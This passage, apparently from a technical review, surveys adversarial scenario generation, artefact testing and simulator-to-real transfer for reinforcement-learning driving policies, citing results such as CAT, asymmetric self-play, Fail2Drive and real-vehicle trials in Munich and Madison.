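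Adaptive stress testing treats the driving policy as a black box. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not another, which could show whether retraining has made a policy worse in any situation. But the search objective does not depend on who caused the crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, write that the search tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

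### Altering recorded traffic

Other methods start with a safe scene and change it until something goes wrong. *KING* (2022) calculates how small changes in the other cars' motion would bring them closer to a collision. It does this efficiently by passing gradients directly through the simple kinematic model that moves the cars. Policies trained by imitation were very sensitive to minor changes in traffic, even when given an accurate map. Adding the new scenarios to their training data significantly improved their collision avoidance.

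A kinematic model keeps cars from jumping sideways, but it allows driving that no person would attempt. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) introduces STRIVE, which searches for collisions using a traffic model trained on recordings. The model represents possible traffic as compact codes. STRIVE adjusts a code until the traffic causes a collision, while favoring codes to which the model assigns high probability. When the researchers replaced the traffic model with a kinematic bicycle model, the scenarios became less realistic and it was harder to find a way to avoid the collisions.

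This search is too slow to repeat throughout training. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured an average of 153 seconds per scene for STRIVE and 3.3 seconds for their own method. A thousand attacks would take about 42 hours with STRIVE and under an hour with their method. Their method also succeeded slightly more often against a trained policy, in 69 per cent of scenes compared with 66 per cent for STRIVE.

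### How a plausibility weight changes the attack

CAT keeps the first second of a nine-second Waymo scene. A motion-prediction network then proposes 32 ways in which one nearby car might continue, each with a probability. CAT compares every proposal with the policy's five latest drives through the scene and calculates

score = P(other car's path) × Σ P(policy's path) × 0.99ᵏ.

The sum covers the drives that would collide with the other car, and k is the time step of first contact. The first factor gives more weight to plausible behaviour, the second gives more weight to places where the policy is likely to be, and the third reduces the weight of later collisions, which are harder to predict. The simulator replays the highest-scoring path while the policy trains.

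Suppose the five drives are equally likely and there are only three proposals:

| Other car's path | Probability | Drives it would hit | First contact | Danger alone | Danger × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.949 | 0 of 5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in late | 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 3 s | 0.44 | 0.022 |
| Swerves across two lanes | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 1 s | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

The swerve scores higher on danger alone, but the cut-in scores about 25 times as high as the swerve when probability is included. Raising the probability to a power w would make its weight adjustable, with w = 1 giving CAT's formula and w = 0 ignoring probability. In this example, the choice switches from the swerve to the cut-in when w rises above about 0.18.

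But the cut-in may not keep the highest score. Once the policy has learned to leave room for it, none of the recent drives would collide with it, so its score falls to zero and the swerve is selected instead. The attacks therefore become stranger as the policy improves. A minimum probability of 0.01 would prevent this, but the policy would then never practise anything rarer.

A traffic model trained mostly on uneventful driving also poorly represents how people behave before real crashes. *RCG* (2025) therefore bases the adversary's behaviour on real crash data.

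### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

The adversary is hard to train because crashes are so rare. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a solution. The method estimates at each moment whether a crash could happen soon, discards the moments when it could not, and joins up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. An adversary trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

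They used the adversary to measure safety, which requires correcting for how often it attacks. If x is everything that happens in a drive, each crash counts with the weight

P(x) / q(x),

where P is the probability of those events in natural traffic and q their probability with the adversary present. On 400-metre drives along a simulated motorway, the crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million in natural traffic and 3.21 in 1,000 with the adversary. The average adversarial crash therefore counts as about one 20,000th of a natural one. About 91,000 drives gave an estimate as precise as 190 million drives in natural traffic.

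Because P comes from a model of natural traffic, the result is only as good as that model. Feng and colleagues left training the driving policy itself for later work.

### A teacher that has to solve its own scenarios

*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), from the company Waabi and the University of Toronto, trains the adversary and the driver together. The adversary is called the teacher, and its reward is

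student's collisions − collisions in the teacher's demonstration + β × realism.

Training starts from a recorded scene. The teacher drives a few randomly chosen cars and the student drives the rest. The scene then runs again with the teacher driving every car. The teacher does best if the student crashes in the first run and nobody crashes in the second. Realism measures how closely both runs match recorded driving, and β sets its weight. The student is rewarded for avoiding collisions and driving realistically.

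The teacher could cheat by attacking the student aggressively and then attacking itself only weakly. The researchers prevent this by copying the attacking cars' actions from one run to the other. They also use a separate network for the demonstration, whose input does not include which car the attackers are targeting.

A proof shows that if neither side can improve while the other stays the same, the student fails a solvable scenario only when every solution is less realistic than the crash by more than 1/β in log-likelihood. A large β can therefore lead the student to choose a realistic crash over an unusual emergency manoeuvre.

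The main test used more than 100 hand-designed motorway emergencies, making it more independent than a test that attacks a policy with the same generator used to train it. The student's cars collided in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.7 per cent after training on scenarios from an adapted version of KING and 40.4 per cent after imitation alone. In recorded motorway traffic the rates were 0, 1.4 and 1.9 per cent.

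### Results of retraining

Mei and colleagues change CAT's approach in two ways. They fine-tune the generator towards solvable attacks, and they train a second network to predict which scenarios the current policy will fail. The policy then trains on those scenarios more often. The prediction uses a "behavioural fingerprint", which consists of the policy's actions in 149 fixed situations, together with its intended actions in the scenario itself.

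Both studies tested policies on about 100 Waymo scenes in the simulator MetaDrive.

| Study | Training | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Replay only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| | Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| | CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |
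| Mei and colleagues | Replay only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| | CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| | Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| | Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Adversarial training, including CAT in both studies, reduced crashes in ordinary traffic as well as under attack. Mei and colleagues' full method needed 41 per cent fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16 per cent. Choosing scenarios by predicted failure appears to have helped more than making the attacks solvable, which changed that rate by little more than 1 percentage point, a difference within the variation between training runs.

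The remaining crash rates are high. Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policy, trained without human data, collided in only 2.7 per cent of replayed Waymo scenes. The simulators and scenes differ, but Mei and colleagues trained for 1 million steps, compared with 20 billion for Cornelisse and colleagues. Mei and colleagues' table therefore shows that adversarial scenarios help a weak policy, and a policy trained for billions of steps may gain less.

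Some evidence comes from larger systems. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that, on a benchmark built on nuPlan, further training on synthetic dangerous interactions improved a policy more than additional ordinary data did. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a follow-up to the dense-learning work that trains on near misses as well as crashes. In simulated tests, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, and they include successful ways of avoiding one. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test facility, says that training on one problem often causes another to appear, which he calls the seesaw problem. The university reports a 90 per cent improvement in safety on the Mcity track but gives no crash rates before or after.

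### Crashes that nobody could avoid

If another car hits the policy's car from the side without warning, the policy gets the same penalty whether it brakes or steers, so it learns nothing about how to respond. It still learns that the situation before the crash was bad, and may stop driving alongside other cars altogether.

Mei and colleagues test for this by having a rule-based expert drive each scenario, and they count an attack as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route. Fine-tuning cut the number of unsolvable attacks from 606 (about 4 per cent) to 20 (about 0.1 per cent), while the average shortest time to collision stayed near 0.58 seconds. The totals match 32 attacks on each of the study's 480 scenes, so they probably include scenes used for the fine-tuning.

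The expert can misclassify which attacks are solvable. It can brake, or accelerate away from a car approaching from behind, but its published rules include no swerve, so the test rejects attacks in which only a swerve could prevent the crash. The expert is also given the exact future path of every vehicle, so it can brake for a car that has not yet emerged from behind a lorry. As a result, some attacks count as solvable even though no driver relying on sensors could avoid the crash.

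*SaFeR* (2026) uses reachability analysis instead of a fixed expert to determine whether any way of driving could keep the two vehicles a minimum distance apart from then on. A network learns to predict this from recorded data, so the result doesn't depend on the expert's habits, but the network can be wrong about situations that the data barely covers.

Requiring a solution also makes the student less safe in emergencies. When Zhang, Biswas and colleagues removed the solvability term, collisions in their motorway emergencies fell from 8.8 to 2.1 per cent. But collisions in ordinary traffic rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent, because the student made unnecessary extreme evasive manoeuvres.

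### Attacks that exploit the simulator

The adversary is also optimised in a simulator, so it can exploit the same flaws as a policy. CAT's attacks are lists of positions and headings, and the simulator moves the attacking car through them even if a real car could not follow that path. The attacking car might accelerate faster than a real car can, or enter the scene almost touching the bumper of the car the policy drives. The policy would then learn to guard against events that cannot happen.

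CAT's motion-prediction network makes impossible movements unlikely but does not rule them out. KING moves the attacking car with a kinematic model, which still lets it corner faster than its tires' grip would allow, so the attacking car needs the same friction and steering limits as the policy's own car. *ScenePilot* (2026) builds such limits into its search for scenarios that are physically feasible but that the policy fails. At each step, it calculates the risk to the policy's car and a measure of feasibility. Developers can adjust how strict the feasibility requirement is.

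A minimum starting distance would prevent scenarios in which another car appears right next to the policy's car. At 10 metres per second, the policy's car needs more than 6 metres to stop. But rejecting every scenario in which something appears within the stopping distance would also exclude realistic ones, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars, where the policy should already have been driving more slowly.

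### Timid driving

Even possible and solvable attacks can distort a policy if they are too common in training, because attacks that discourage reckless cut-ins can also discourage reasonable merges. Suppose, as in the domain-randomisation example, that a sensible merge gains 2 points but loses 50 if the driver behind accelerates into the gap, which happens once in 10,000 merges on real roads. If the adversary causes this in more than about 4 per cent of training merges, the policy scores higher by never merging.

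The rule-based attacks in the table had this effect, reducing ordinary crashes but also cutting the share of its route that the policy completed from 73 to 62 per cent. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained camera-free, lidar-based systems on their teacher's scenarios. One had previously crashed in 52 per cent of the motorway emergencies and stopped colliding in them after training. In ordinary traffic, where it had not been crashing anyway, it covered 35 per cent less distance. Training directly on the hand-designed emergencies had almost the same effect, so the problem was not specific to the teacher.

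*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Retraining reduced failures in unfamiliar scenes by 30 to 37.5 per cent, but average acceleration in those scenes fell by 98 per cent in one setting and 131 per cent in another. The 131 per cent fall means that the car was slowing down on average.

A policy can keep its crash rate low by driving too cautiously, so developers also need to measure speed and route completion in ordinary traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares a policy trained with its own generator to one trained with CAT. Their collision rates in ordinary traffic were statistically indistinguishable, at 16 and 18 per cent respectively, but the policy trained with the paper's generator drove 29 per cent faster and completed 77 per cent of its route, compared with 67 per cent for the CAT policy.

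The usual protection against training on too many attacks is to mix in ordinary scenes, which leaves less time for practising emergencies. *SPHINX* (2026), for example, adds its generated scenarios to the original training data. How many attacks are too many depends on what the attacks are like. Mei and colleagues raised the chance of generating a new attack in each episode from zero to 90 per cent by halfway through training, yet their policy completed more of its ordinary routes than one trained on replay alone.

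The weights that Feng and colleagues use for testing could also correct for the extra crashes in training. A crash that the adversary makes 5,000 times more common would count 1/5,000 as much, so the estimated value of merging would stay accurate. But developers would have to know how often drivers really accelerate into a gap, and an event that happens once in 10,000 merges is hard to measure.

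## Testing a trained policy for reliance on artefacts

A trained policy's scores don't show which artefacts it relies on. A developer can look for them in four steps: watch recordings of the policy, alter one feature at a time, move the policy to another simulator, and correct the suspected artefact and retrain. Each step takes more resources than the last, and its results help the developer choose what to try in the next.

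### Watching failures and successes

A collision rate doesn't show what caused the collisions. Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 of their policies' failures in Waymax. In 20 per cent, another vehicle had appeared in front of the policy's car or inside it, which can hardly be blamed on the policy. Another 32 per cent do call for better driving, because the car hit the edge of the road, either by driving too close or by swinging its rear end out as it turned away.

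Reviewing only failures will miss many exploits, because an exploit earns reward and the simulator may record it as a success. Developers should also watch the episodes that scored best, especially those where the policy beat a competent driver. In Waymax, the two Tartu policies made 162 and 207 per cent of the human drivers' progress along the route. Some of the extra progress may be harmless, but the published Waymax results include no measure of red-light violations, so a car that ran a light where the human had waited would just appear to make more progress.

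The first version of PlanT, the planner that Gerstenecker and colleagues later rebuilt, matched an expert's performance on an early CARLA benchmark. It also ignored pedestrians, failed to respect stop signs and drove unnaturally slowly. The benchmark did not penalise slow driving, and at such low speeds the pedestrians no longer mattered. Watching the car drive would have revealed these faults, which the score did not reflect.

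If an exploit occurs in 1 per cent of successful episodes, a viewer needs to watch about 300 randomly chosen recordings of those episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The viewer should find it sooner by first sorting the recordings by a measurement such as sideways acceleration or time spent in the oncoming lane. Watching can suggest why a car behaved as it did, but an experiment is needed to confirm the explanation.

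### Changing one feature at a time

In a paired test, the policy drives the same scene twice, with only one feature changed between runs. Sisask and colleagues ran each of their 63 junction meetings once with the stop line visible to the policy and once with it hidden.

Hiding the line changed the outcome in one meeting. The car on the side road went first when the line was visible and gave way when it was hidden. A policy that had learned what the line means would have done the opposite. The tests therefore gave no evidence that the policy used the lines to decide who yields.

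That does not show that the policy never uses the lines. If the 63 meetings were a random sample, one change would be compatible with the lines mattering in up to about 7 per cent of such meetings. The policy might also use the lines when no other car is near, or get the same information from the shape of the junction, in which case hiding the lines would change nothing.

A change in behaviour is much more informative. The road, the other car and the starting positions are the same in both runs, so if many more of the cars had changed who yielded, the stop lines would have been the only explanation. This assumes that identical runs give identical results. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, developers should first repeat the unaltered scene several times to see how much the outcome varies.

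*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applied the paired design to full CARLA routes and found large changes in performance. The two routes in each of its 100 pairs have the same location and traffic but differ in one thing, such as the objects blocking the lane. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at ordinary roadworks and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. Without the sign, TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0, while the camera-only SimLingo fell from 76 to 56. The researchers infer that TransFuser++ had overfitted to how CARLA's roadworks look in lidar data.

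The researchers also ran a rule-based expert on every route to check whether the altered scenes were simply harder. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent, while PlanT 2.0's fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Across the seven learned models, the average relative fall was 22.8 per cent. These models learned from demonstrations, but the same test works on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

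Even when a score changes clearly, testers need to check the recordings to see why. When researchers covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. The model still recognised the signs, but it stopped further from the line, and CARLA penalised it for that.

A paired test also cannot show whether a policy is wrong to rely on a feature. If the Tartu policy had responded to stop lines, that would have been desirable, because real drivers are supposed to respond to them. To test the red-light detour, developers could extend the red line across the oncoming lane in one run of each pair. A car that drives round the short line but waits at the long one is responding to the line's length, which has no meaning in the traffic code.

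### Moving the policy to another simulator

Paired tests only cover features that someone thought to alter. Testing in a second simulator changes many features at once, including some that nobody suspected, but a drop in score is then harder to interpret.

The Tartu Transformer's driving score of 29 on one set of CARLA routes has at least three kinds of cause, which cannot be distinguished from the score alone. The first is an exploit, the detour round the red stop line. The second is unfamiliar roads. The car sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns that it had room to complete, probably because Tartu has few like them. The third is a difference in rules, which accounted for most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected.

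Rule differences are the easiest to isolate, because developers can score the same recorded drive under both sets of rules. If the drop in score disappears under the training simulator's rules, it came from the rules rather than from a change in how the policy drives. *UniLab* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it moves each robot policy between two physics simulators, in both directions. It keeps the reward weights from training, so that a change in the results reflects the simulator rather than a new definition of reward.

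To isolate the effect of physics, *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two policies with the same scenes, observations and rewards. One drove a kinematic bicycle model, and the other drove a car with suspension, wheels and contact forces simulated by the physics engine PhysX. Each policy was then tested with both vehicle models on 64 new road layouts.

| Trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Collided |
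|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle model | PhysX | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| PhysX | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% |
| PhysX | PhysX | 80.1% | 4.6% |

The policy trained on the bicycle model reached fewer than half as many goals once the physics changed. Zhu, Li and colleagues describe the reverse transfer, to the bicycle model, as a success, with 99.5 per cent of cars reaching their goals, but nearly half of those cars hit another car. The test lets cars continue after a collision, so a car that crashes can still reach its goal. The researchers attribute the crashes to the policy steering against forces that the bicycle model lacks.

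The table doesn't show how much of either fall comes from exploits. A policy that had never cornered too fast could still fail with PhysX because its steering no longer fitted the car. A direct check is to run the policy in the training simulator again and calculate its sideways acceleration in every bend. If the acceleration regularly exceeded what tyres can supply, the policy was benefiting from the missing grip limit. If it stayed well below, the problem is more likely an ordinary transfer error.

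The more detailed simulator can also be wrong. The PhysX car is a simplified version fitted to another simulated car, and its developers have not checked the friction model against measured braking or cornering forces. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, does not treat a comparison as stronger evidence just because more of its components are physical.

A second simulator can also change which policy looks best. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, recorded eight hours of human driving in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They fitted several models of the car's motion to the data, used each model in GPUDrive to train policies to follow a path, and then tested the policies on a race track in BeamNG. The last column gives the average change between successive steering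 commands on a scale from −1 to 1, so lower values mean smoother steering.

| Model used in training | Prediction error after 1 s | Success in GPUDrive | Steering change in BeamNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model with learned controls | 0.54 m | 91.7% | 0.018 |
| Learned model with tyre physics | 0.33 m | 92.1% | 0.007 |
| Transformer, no built-in physics | 0.21 m | 94.4% | 0.034 |

The Transformer predicted the car's motion best and produced the most successful policy in GPUDrive, but that policy steered least smoothly in BeamNG. Gu and colleagues suggest that a flexible model may contain subtle errors that reinforcement learning exploits. This is plausible because the policy could use manoeuvres that are missing from the recorded human driving. However, all three policies finished the lap and stayed equally close to the path, so the Transformer's policy did worse mainly in smoothness.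 Comparing the Transformer's predictions with BeamNG's on the manoeuvres the policy uses most would test whether it exploits errors in the model.

Cross-simulator tests need closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven methods and found no correlation between their distance from the human's recorded path and their driving score in CARLA.

### Checking the simulator against real drives

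Any simulator used to test a policy needs to be checked against reality itself. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* tests six versions of a policy in the world model and on real vehicles. It reports that the two rankings match, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts successes and the other counts faults.

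With only six versions, a standard calculation gives the first correlation a 95 per cent range of about −0.24 to −0.99. A correlation across versions also cannot reveal an exploit that all of them share, because such an exploit would raise every simulated score without changing the ranking.

Paired drives, real and simulated, can correct for such a shared error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method that amounts to

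estimated real rate = simulated rate + average (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Developers estimate the simulated rate from many runs and the correction from a few pairs. The method needs 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials than real testing alone for a similarly precise estimate, which is a modest saving. Developers also have to measure the correction again whenever the policy or the conditions change, including after further training, which may lead the policy to an exploit that none of the earlier pairs contained.

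### Correcting the artefact and retraining

Retraining takes the most computation, but it is the most direct test of whether an artefact made a behaviour worthwhile. For the red-light detour, developers would first run the finished policy in a simulator that penalises any car for entering the junction on red. By the earlier rough figures, a detour that scored 0.45 more than a ten-second wait would now score 0.55 less. They would then train a new policy with the corrected penalty and the rest of the reward unchanged.

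If the new policy waits at red lights, the short stop line probably made the detour worthwhile. If it finds another way round, perhaps through a car park beside the junction, the correction was incomplete. Developers should train several policies with each version of the simulator and count how many take the detour, because a single training run can miss the exploit by chance. Gigaflow's policy, for example, almost never ran red lights despite what seem to be similar stop lines.

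Losing an exploit should lower the new policy's score, because the policy no longer collects the unearned reward. But a correction can also make driving harder for a policy that exploited nothing. With PhysX, the policy that Zhu, Li and colleagues trained reached 80 per cent of its goals, compared with 100 per cent for the one trained and tested on the bicycle model. Some of that 20-point gap may come from lost shortcuts, and some from the extra difficulty of controlling a more realistic car.

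They also trained a policy with wet roads in 10 per cent of its simulated worlds, and gave it the road's wetness as an input. On a moderately wet road, it reached as many goals as a policy trained only on dry roads. However, the hardest braking that would have been needed to avoid a crash averaged 27.8 m/s² for the new policy and 58.7 m/s² for the old one. Both figures are far beyond what any tyre can supply, so neither policy was driving safely. The new policy also did better on dry roads, which suggests that part of the gap is variation between training runs.

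### Scores that depend on knowing the test

A policy can do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the same material. Gerstenecker and colleagues measured this effect with the planner PlanT 2.0. CARLA's official validation routes are all in one town, which supplied almost 40 per cent of the planner's training data. Its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when they trained it without those data. They repeated the remaining data to replace what they had removed, so less varied training may explain part of the fall.

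Tuning can also target single scenarios. For example, the same researchers hid stationary pedestrians from the planner, though they don't report how many points this gained. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that 20 per cent of their policy's infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to anyone. They argue that avoiding these infractions would require "drastic overfitting" to that kind of scenario.

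Testers can run a single set of network weights on several benchmarks, as KE:SAI did on six, because tuning for one benchmark's quirks is less likely to help on the others. They can also vary the conditions that training held fixed. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) warns that a controller can look highly reliable on the road surface and starting state it trained with. In 1,152 CARLA trials that went beyond those conditions, only 16.9 per cent met the acceptance criteria.

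### How much crash-free driving is enough

Crashes are so rare among human drivers that a policy needs an enormous test to match them convincingly. If a policy crashed at exactly the police-reported rate for American drivers, once per 829,000 km, with each crash independent of the others, its chance of driving d kilometres without one would be

e^(−d / 829,000).

This chance falls to 5 per cent at d = 829,000 × ln 20, or about 2.5 million km. Driving that far without a crash therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the policy's crash rate is below the human one. Each crash during the test increases the required distance.

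| Crashes during the test | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 million km |
| 1 | 3.9 million km |
| 2 | 5.2 million km |

Standard benchmarks fall far short of this. Waymax's 44,097 scenes cover less than 100 metres each, so a policy that completed them all without a crash would have driven at most about 4,400 km. That rules out only crash rates above roughly one per 1,500 km. The scenes may be harder than average driving, but the shortfall is more than 500-fold.

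Simulators can easily cover the distance. At Gigaflow's published cost, 2.5 million km takes less than $13 of computing, whereas one real car averaging 40 km/h would have to drive day and night for seven years. But cheap tests also make it easy for a developer to keep trying until a version passes by luck. If 20 versions all crash exactly as often as people do, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will complete the distance without a crash. The developer should therefore repeat the test on new scenes for any version that passes.

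The confidence level accounts only for chance in the sample of simulated drives, not for errors in the simulator. Gigaflow's policy went more than 3 million km between incidents, but it was driving among copies of itself. In a simulator with no limit on tyre grip, a policy could take every bend at a speed impossible on a real road and still complete 2.5 million km without a crash.

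## Putting simulator-trained policies on real roads

Testing a policy in a real car can expose flaws that every simulator shares, because the tyres, weather and other drivers are real. Few researchers have published such a test. Steinecker and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, write that most research on reinforcement learning for driving is still limited to simulation or open-loop tests. In their two recent papers, they name fewer than ten earlier projects that used reinforcement learning on full-size vehicles.

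### Early transfers

Two well-known transfers from 2018 used imitation, which gave the policies no reward to maximize by exploiting their simulators. Matthias Müller and colleagues trained a policy in CARLA and used it to drive a one-fifth-scale truck. The policy received images with the road already labelled and returned waypoints for a conventional controller, so it didn't depend on CARLA's textures or pedal controls. The British company Wayve trained a network to translate between simulated and real images. Its car then followed lanes on real roads, although all the steering examples came from simulation.

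In work published in 2020, Błażej Osiński and colleagues trained a driving policy with reinforcement learning in CARLA and put it on a full-size car. Steinecker and colleagues call its control rudimentary because it only steered, at constant speed. Since the policy could not choose its speed, it could not learn to take bends too fast.

### Following a virtual car

The first Munich paper (2025) is the one described earlier, in which a controller makes the real car follow a virtual car that obeys the policy exactly. Steinecker and colleagues steer with the Stanley controller, a standard formula that corrects the car's heading and its sideways distance from a path. For speed they use

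real acceleration = virtual acceleration + 1.5 × distance behind + 1.0 × speed difference,

in metres and seconds. The distance is measured to a reference point one time step behind the virtual car. At 11 metres per second this point is 1.1 metres back, and the virtual car pauses if the real one falls more than 2.2 metres behind. With the average errors in the test, 6.8 centimetres and 0.11 metres per second, the correction is only about 0.2 m/s².

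They tested this on a closed, paved area at the university. The car drove 1.9 km at up to about 40 km/h, without traffic, using precise satellite positioning to locate itself. Its sideways error averaged 2.9 centimetres and reached at most 18.5. The largest error along the path was 50 centimetres, when the car set off. The virtual car had to pause at the start and skip ahead just before the final stop. The paper does not report whether a safety driver was on board or had to intervene.

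These errors measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one. The paper does not assess how well the policy drove. The route and target speeds came from a human drive, so every bend could be driven at its target speed. The paper claims that the policy is robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but a single run on one surface cannot test this claim.

### Two cars on a harder track

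In September 2026, the same group trained a policy with PPO on 3,800 randomly generated maps (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026, *MILER*). Each map divides the ground into drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) and non-drivable areas. Training took a billion steps and 68 hours on one graphics card. On the real car, a separate network builds the same kind of map from camera and lidar data, and software shifts it to the virtual car's position before the policy receives it.

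Two cars, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, each attempted three laps of a 3 km test track with hairpins, obstacles, gravel and tall grass. The policy had trained with only the lighter car's wheelbase. Together the cars drove 17.3 km without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. In the paper's comparison, the only earlier off-road test with a reported speed reached about 12 km/h. The track had no moving traffic. The heavier car did not finish its last lap because it stopped at a gap it had driven through one lap earlier. In rain and fading light, the perception network had marked too much of the gap as blocked.

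The policy also kept its speed down in training when asked for more than 40 km/h. Steinecker and colleagues attribute this to its limited view, since the map extends at most 30 metres ahead. With the gentle braking they allow, stopping takes 28.4 metres from 35 km/h and, by the same calculation, about 36 metres from 40 km/h. The simulator gave the policy no information from beyond the map's range, so it had no opportunity to learn to drive too fast to stop within that range.

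One artefact remains in the maps: a patch of ground keeps its label in simulation, but on the real car a patch that looked drivable from a distance may turn out to be blocked. A policy that strays far from its waypoints to use such a patch could get stuck. To limit this, the reward for progress is smaller far from the waypoints, though the researchers say this also stops the policy from taking wider and faster lines around obstacles.

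### From a perfect map to one camera

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) started with policies that already drove in CARLA and replaced the two things a real van could not supply. The main policy, DriveVLM-RL, took in a perfect overhead map with 14 layers, including road, vehicles and pedestrians, and produced CARLA's steering and pedal commands. It had learned from a reward based partly on a vision-language model's judgement of the scene, and that model is used only in training.

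The researchers first changed the policy's output to a path curvature and a target speed, which a simple controller can convert into commands for any vehicle. They trained a new policy with this output for about a million steps. They then replaced the perfect map with one made by labelling the image from a single front camera and projecting it onto flat ground, and trained for another 500,000 steps.

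The table gives results from CARLA on ten routes in the town used for training, with three runs of each.

| Map | Actions | Routes completed safely | Average distance | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | CARLA's own | 57% | 187 m | 0.20 |
| Perfect | Curvature and speed | 37% | 118 m | 0.30 |
| Camera | Curvature and speed | 27% | 100 m | 0.30 |
| Camera, no retraining | CARLA's own | 20% | 84 m | 0.20 |

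The two changes more than halved the success rate. The retrained policy succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, compared with 6 when the camera map was used without retraining. That difference could easily be chance, and the retrained policy collided slightly more often.

The camera map is also inaccurate. Its road area and that of the perfect map overlapped by 35 per cent of their combined area. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 1 per cent, mostly because the projection puts objects in the wrong place. Of the 22 failed runs with this map, 13 ended at a red light and 9 in a collision.

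On 23 December 2025 the policy drove a full-size electric Ford van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the streets were closed to other traffic. A safety driver was on board, and software capped the speed at 15 km/h. The van completed 18 of 20 trials following another vehicle, 16 of 20 passing a parked vehicle and cones, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby. With so few trials, the last result is compatible with a true success rate from about 53 to 89 per cent. The rates are higher than in CARLA because the tasks were much easier, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

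It is hard to tell how much of the stopping came from the policy. Before the trials, the researchers ran recorded camera images through the policy without moving the van. When a hazard detector flagged the pedestrian scene, the policy's requested speed fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h, still twice the cap. The published code also brakes fully if an obstacle comes within a set distance. The stop shown in the paper was gradual, which suggests that the policy was slowing the van, but the results do not show how often the code braked instead. The reward was calculated only for analysis and did not affect the van, although the paper describes it turning negative and triggering the stop.

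The paper also proves a lower bound on real performance, with separate losses for image labelling, vehicle control and remaining differences in what the policy observes. If each reward lies between 0 and R, the loss from the last of these can be as large as

2Rδ / (1 − γ)²,

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the training and road observations differ. The return itself cannot exceed R / (1 − γ). With the paper's γ of 0.98, the bound therefore guarantees nothing once δ exceeds 0.01. It also has no term for other drivers who behave differently from CARLA's, so it would not cover a policy that exploits simulated traffic.

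### A company's cars in city traffic

*DriveZero* reports the only one of these recent tests conducted in ordinary city traffic. Xiaomi's developers state that their reinforcement-learning policy, trained with self-play and randomisation, has driven a small fleet of cars on urban roads. Other drivers there react to the policy, so the deployment could reveal whether the policy relies on them to brake. Readers would need the distance driven, the number of interventions and the cause of each to judge whether it does.

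### What caused the failures

The university tests took place in much easier conditions than ordinary driving.

| Test | Setting | Top speed | Amount of driving | Moving traffic | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025 | Closed paved area | About 40 km/h | 1.9 km | None | Not reported |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026 | Test track, partly off-road | 33.6 km/h | 17.3 km | None | None, but one unfinished lap |
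| Huang and colleagues | Two streets in Madison | Capped at 15 km/h | 60 trials | A lead vehicle, a pedestrian | At least 4 |

None of the failures is clearly an exploit. When the heavier Munich car stopped in the rain, the error was in perception, since stopping was correct given the map the policy received.

The Munich group also removed the virtual car and sent the policy's commands straight to the heavier car. The car sometimes oscillated, missed the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. This was probably an ordinary transfer error. The same car got through that curve when a controller followed the policy's path, so the path did not depend on impossible physics. The policy had not learned to allow for the real car's delays.

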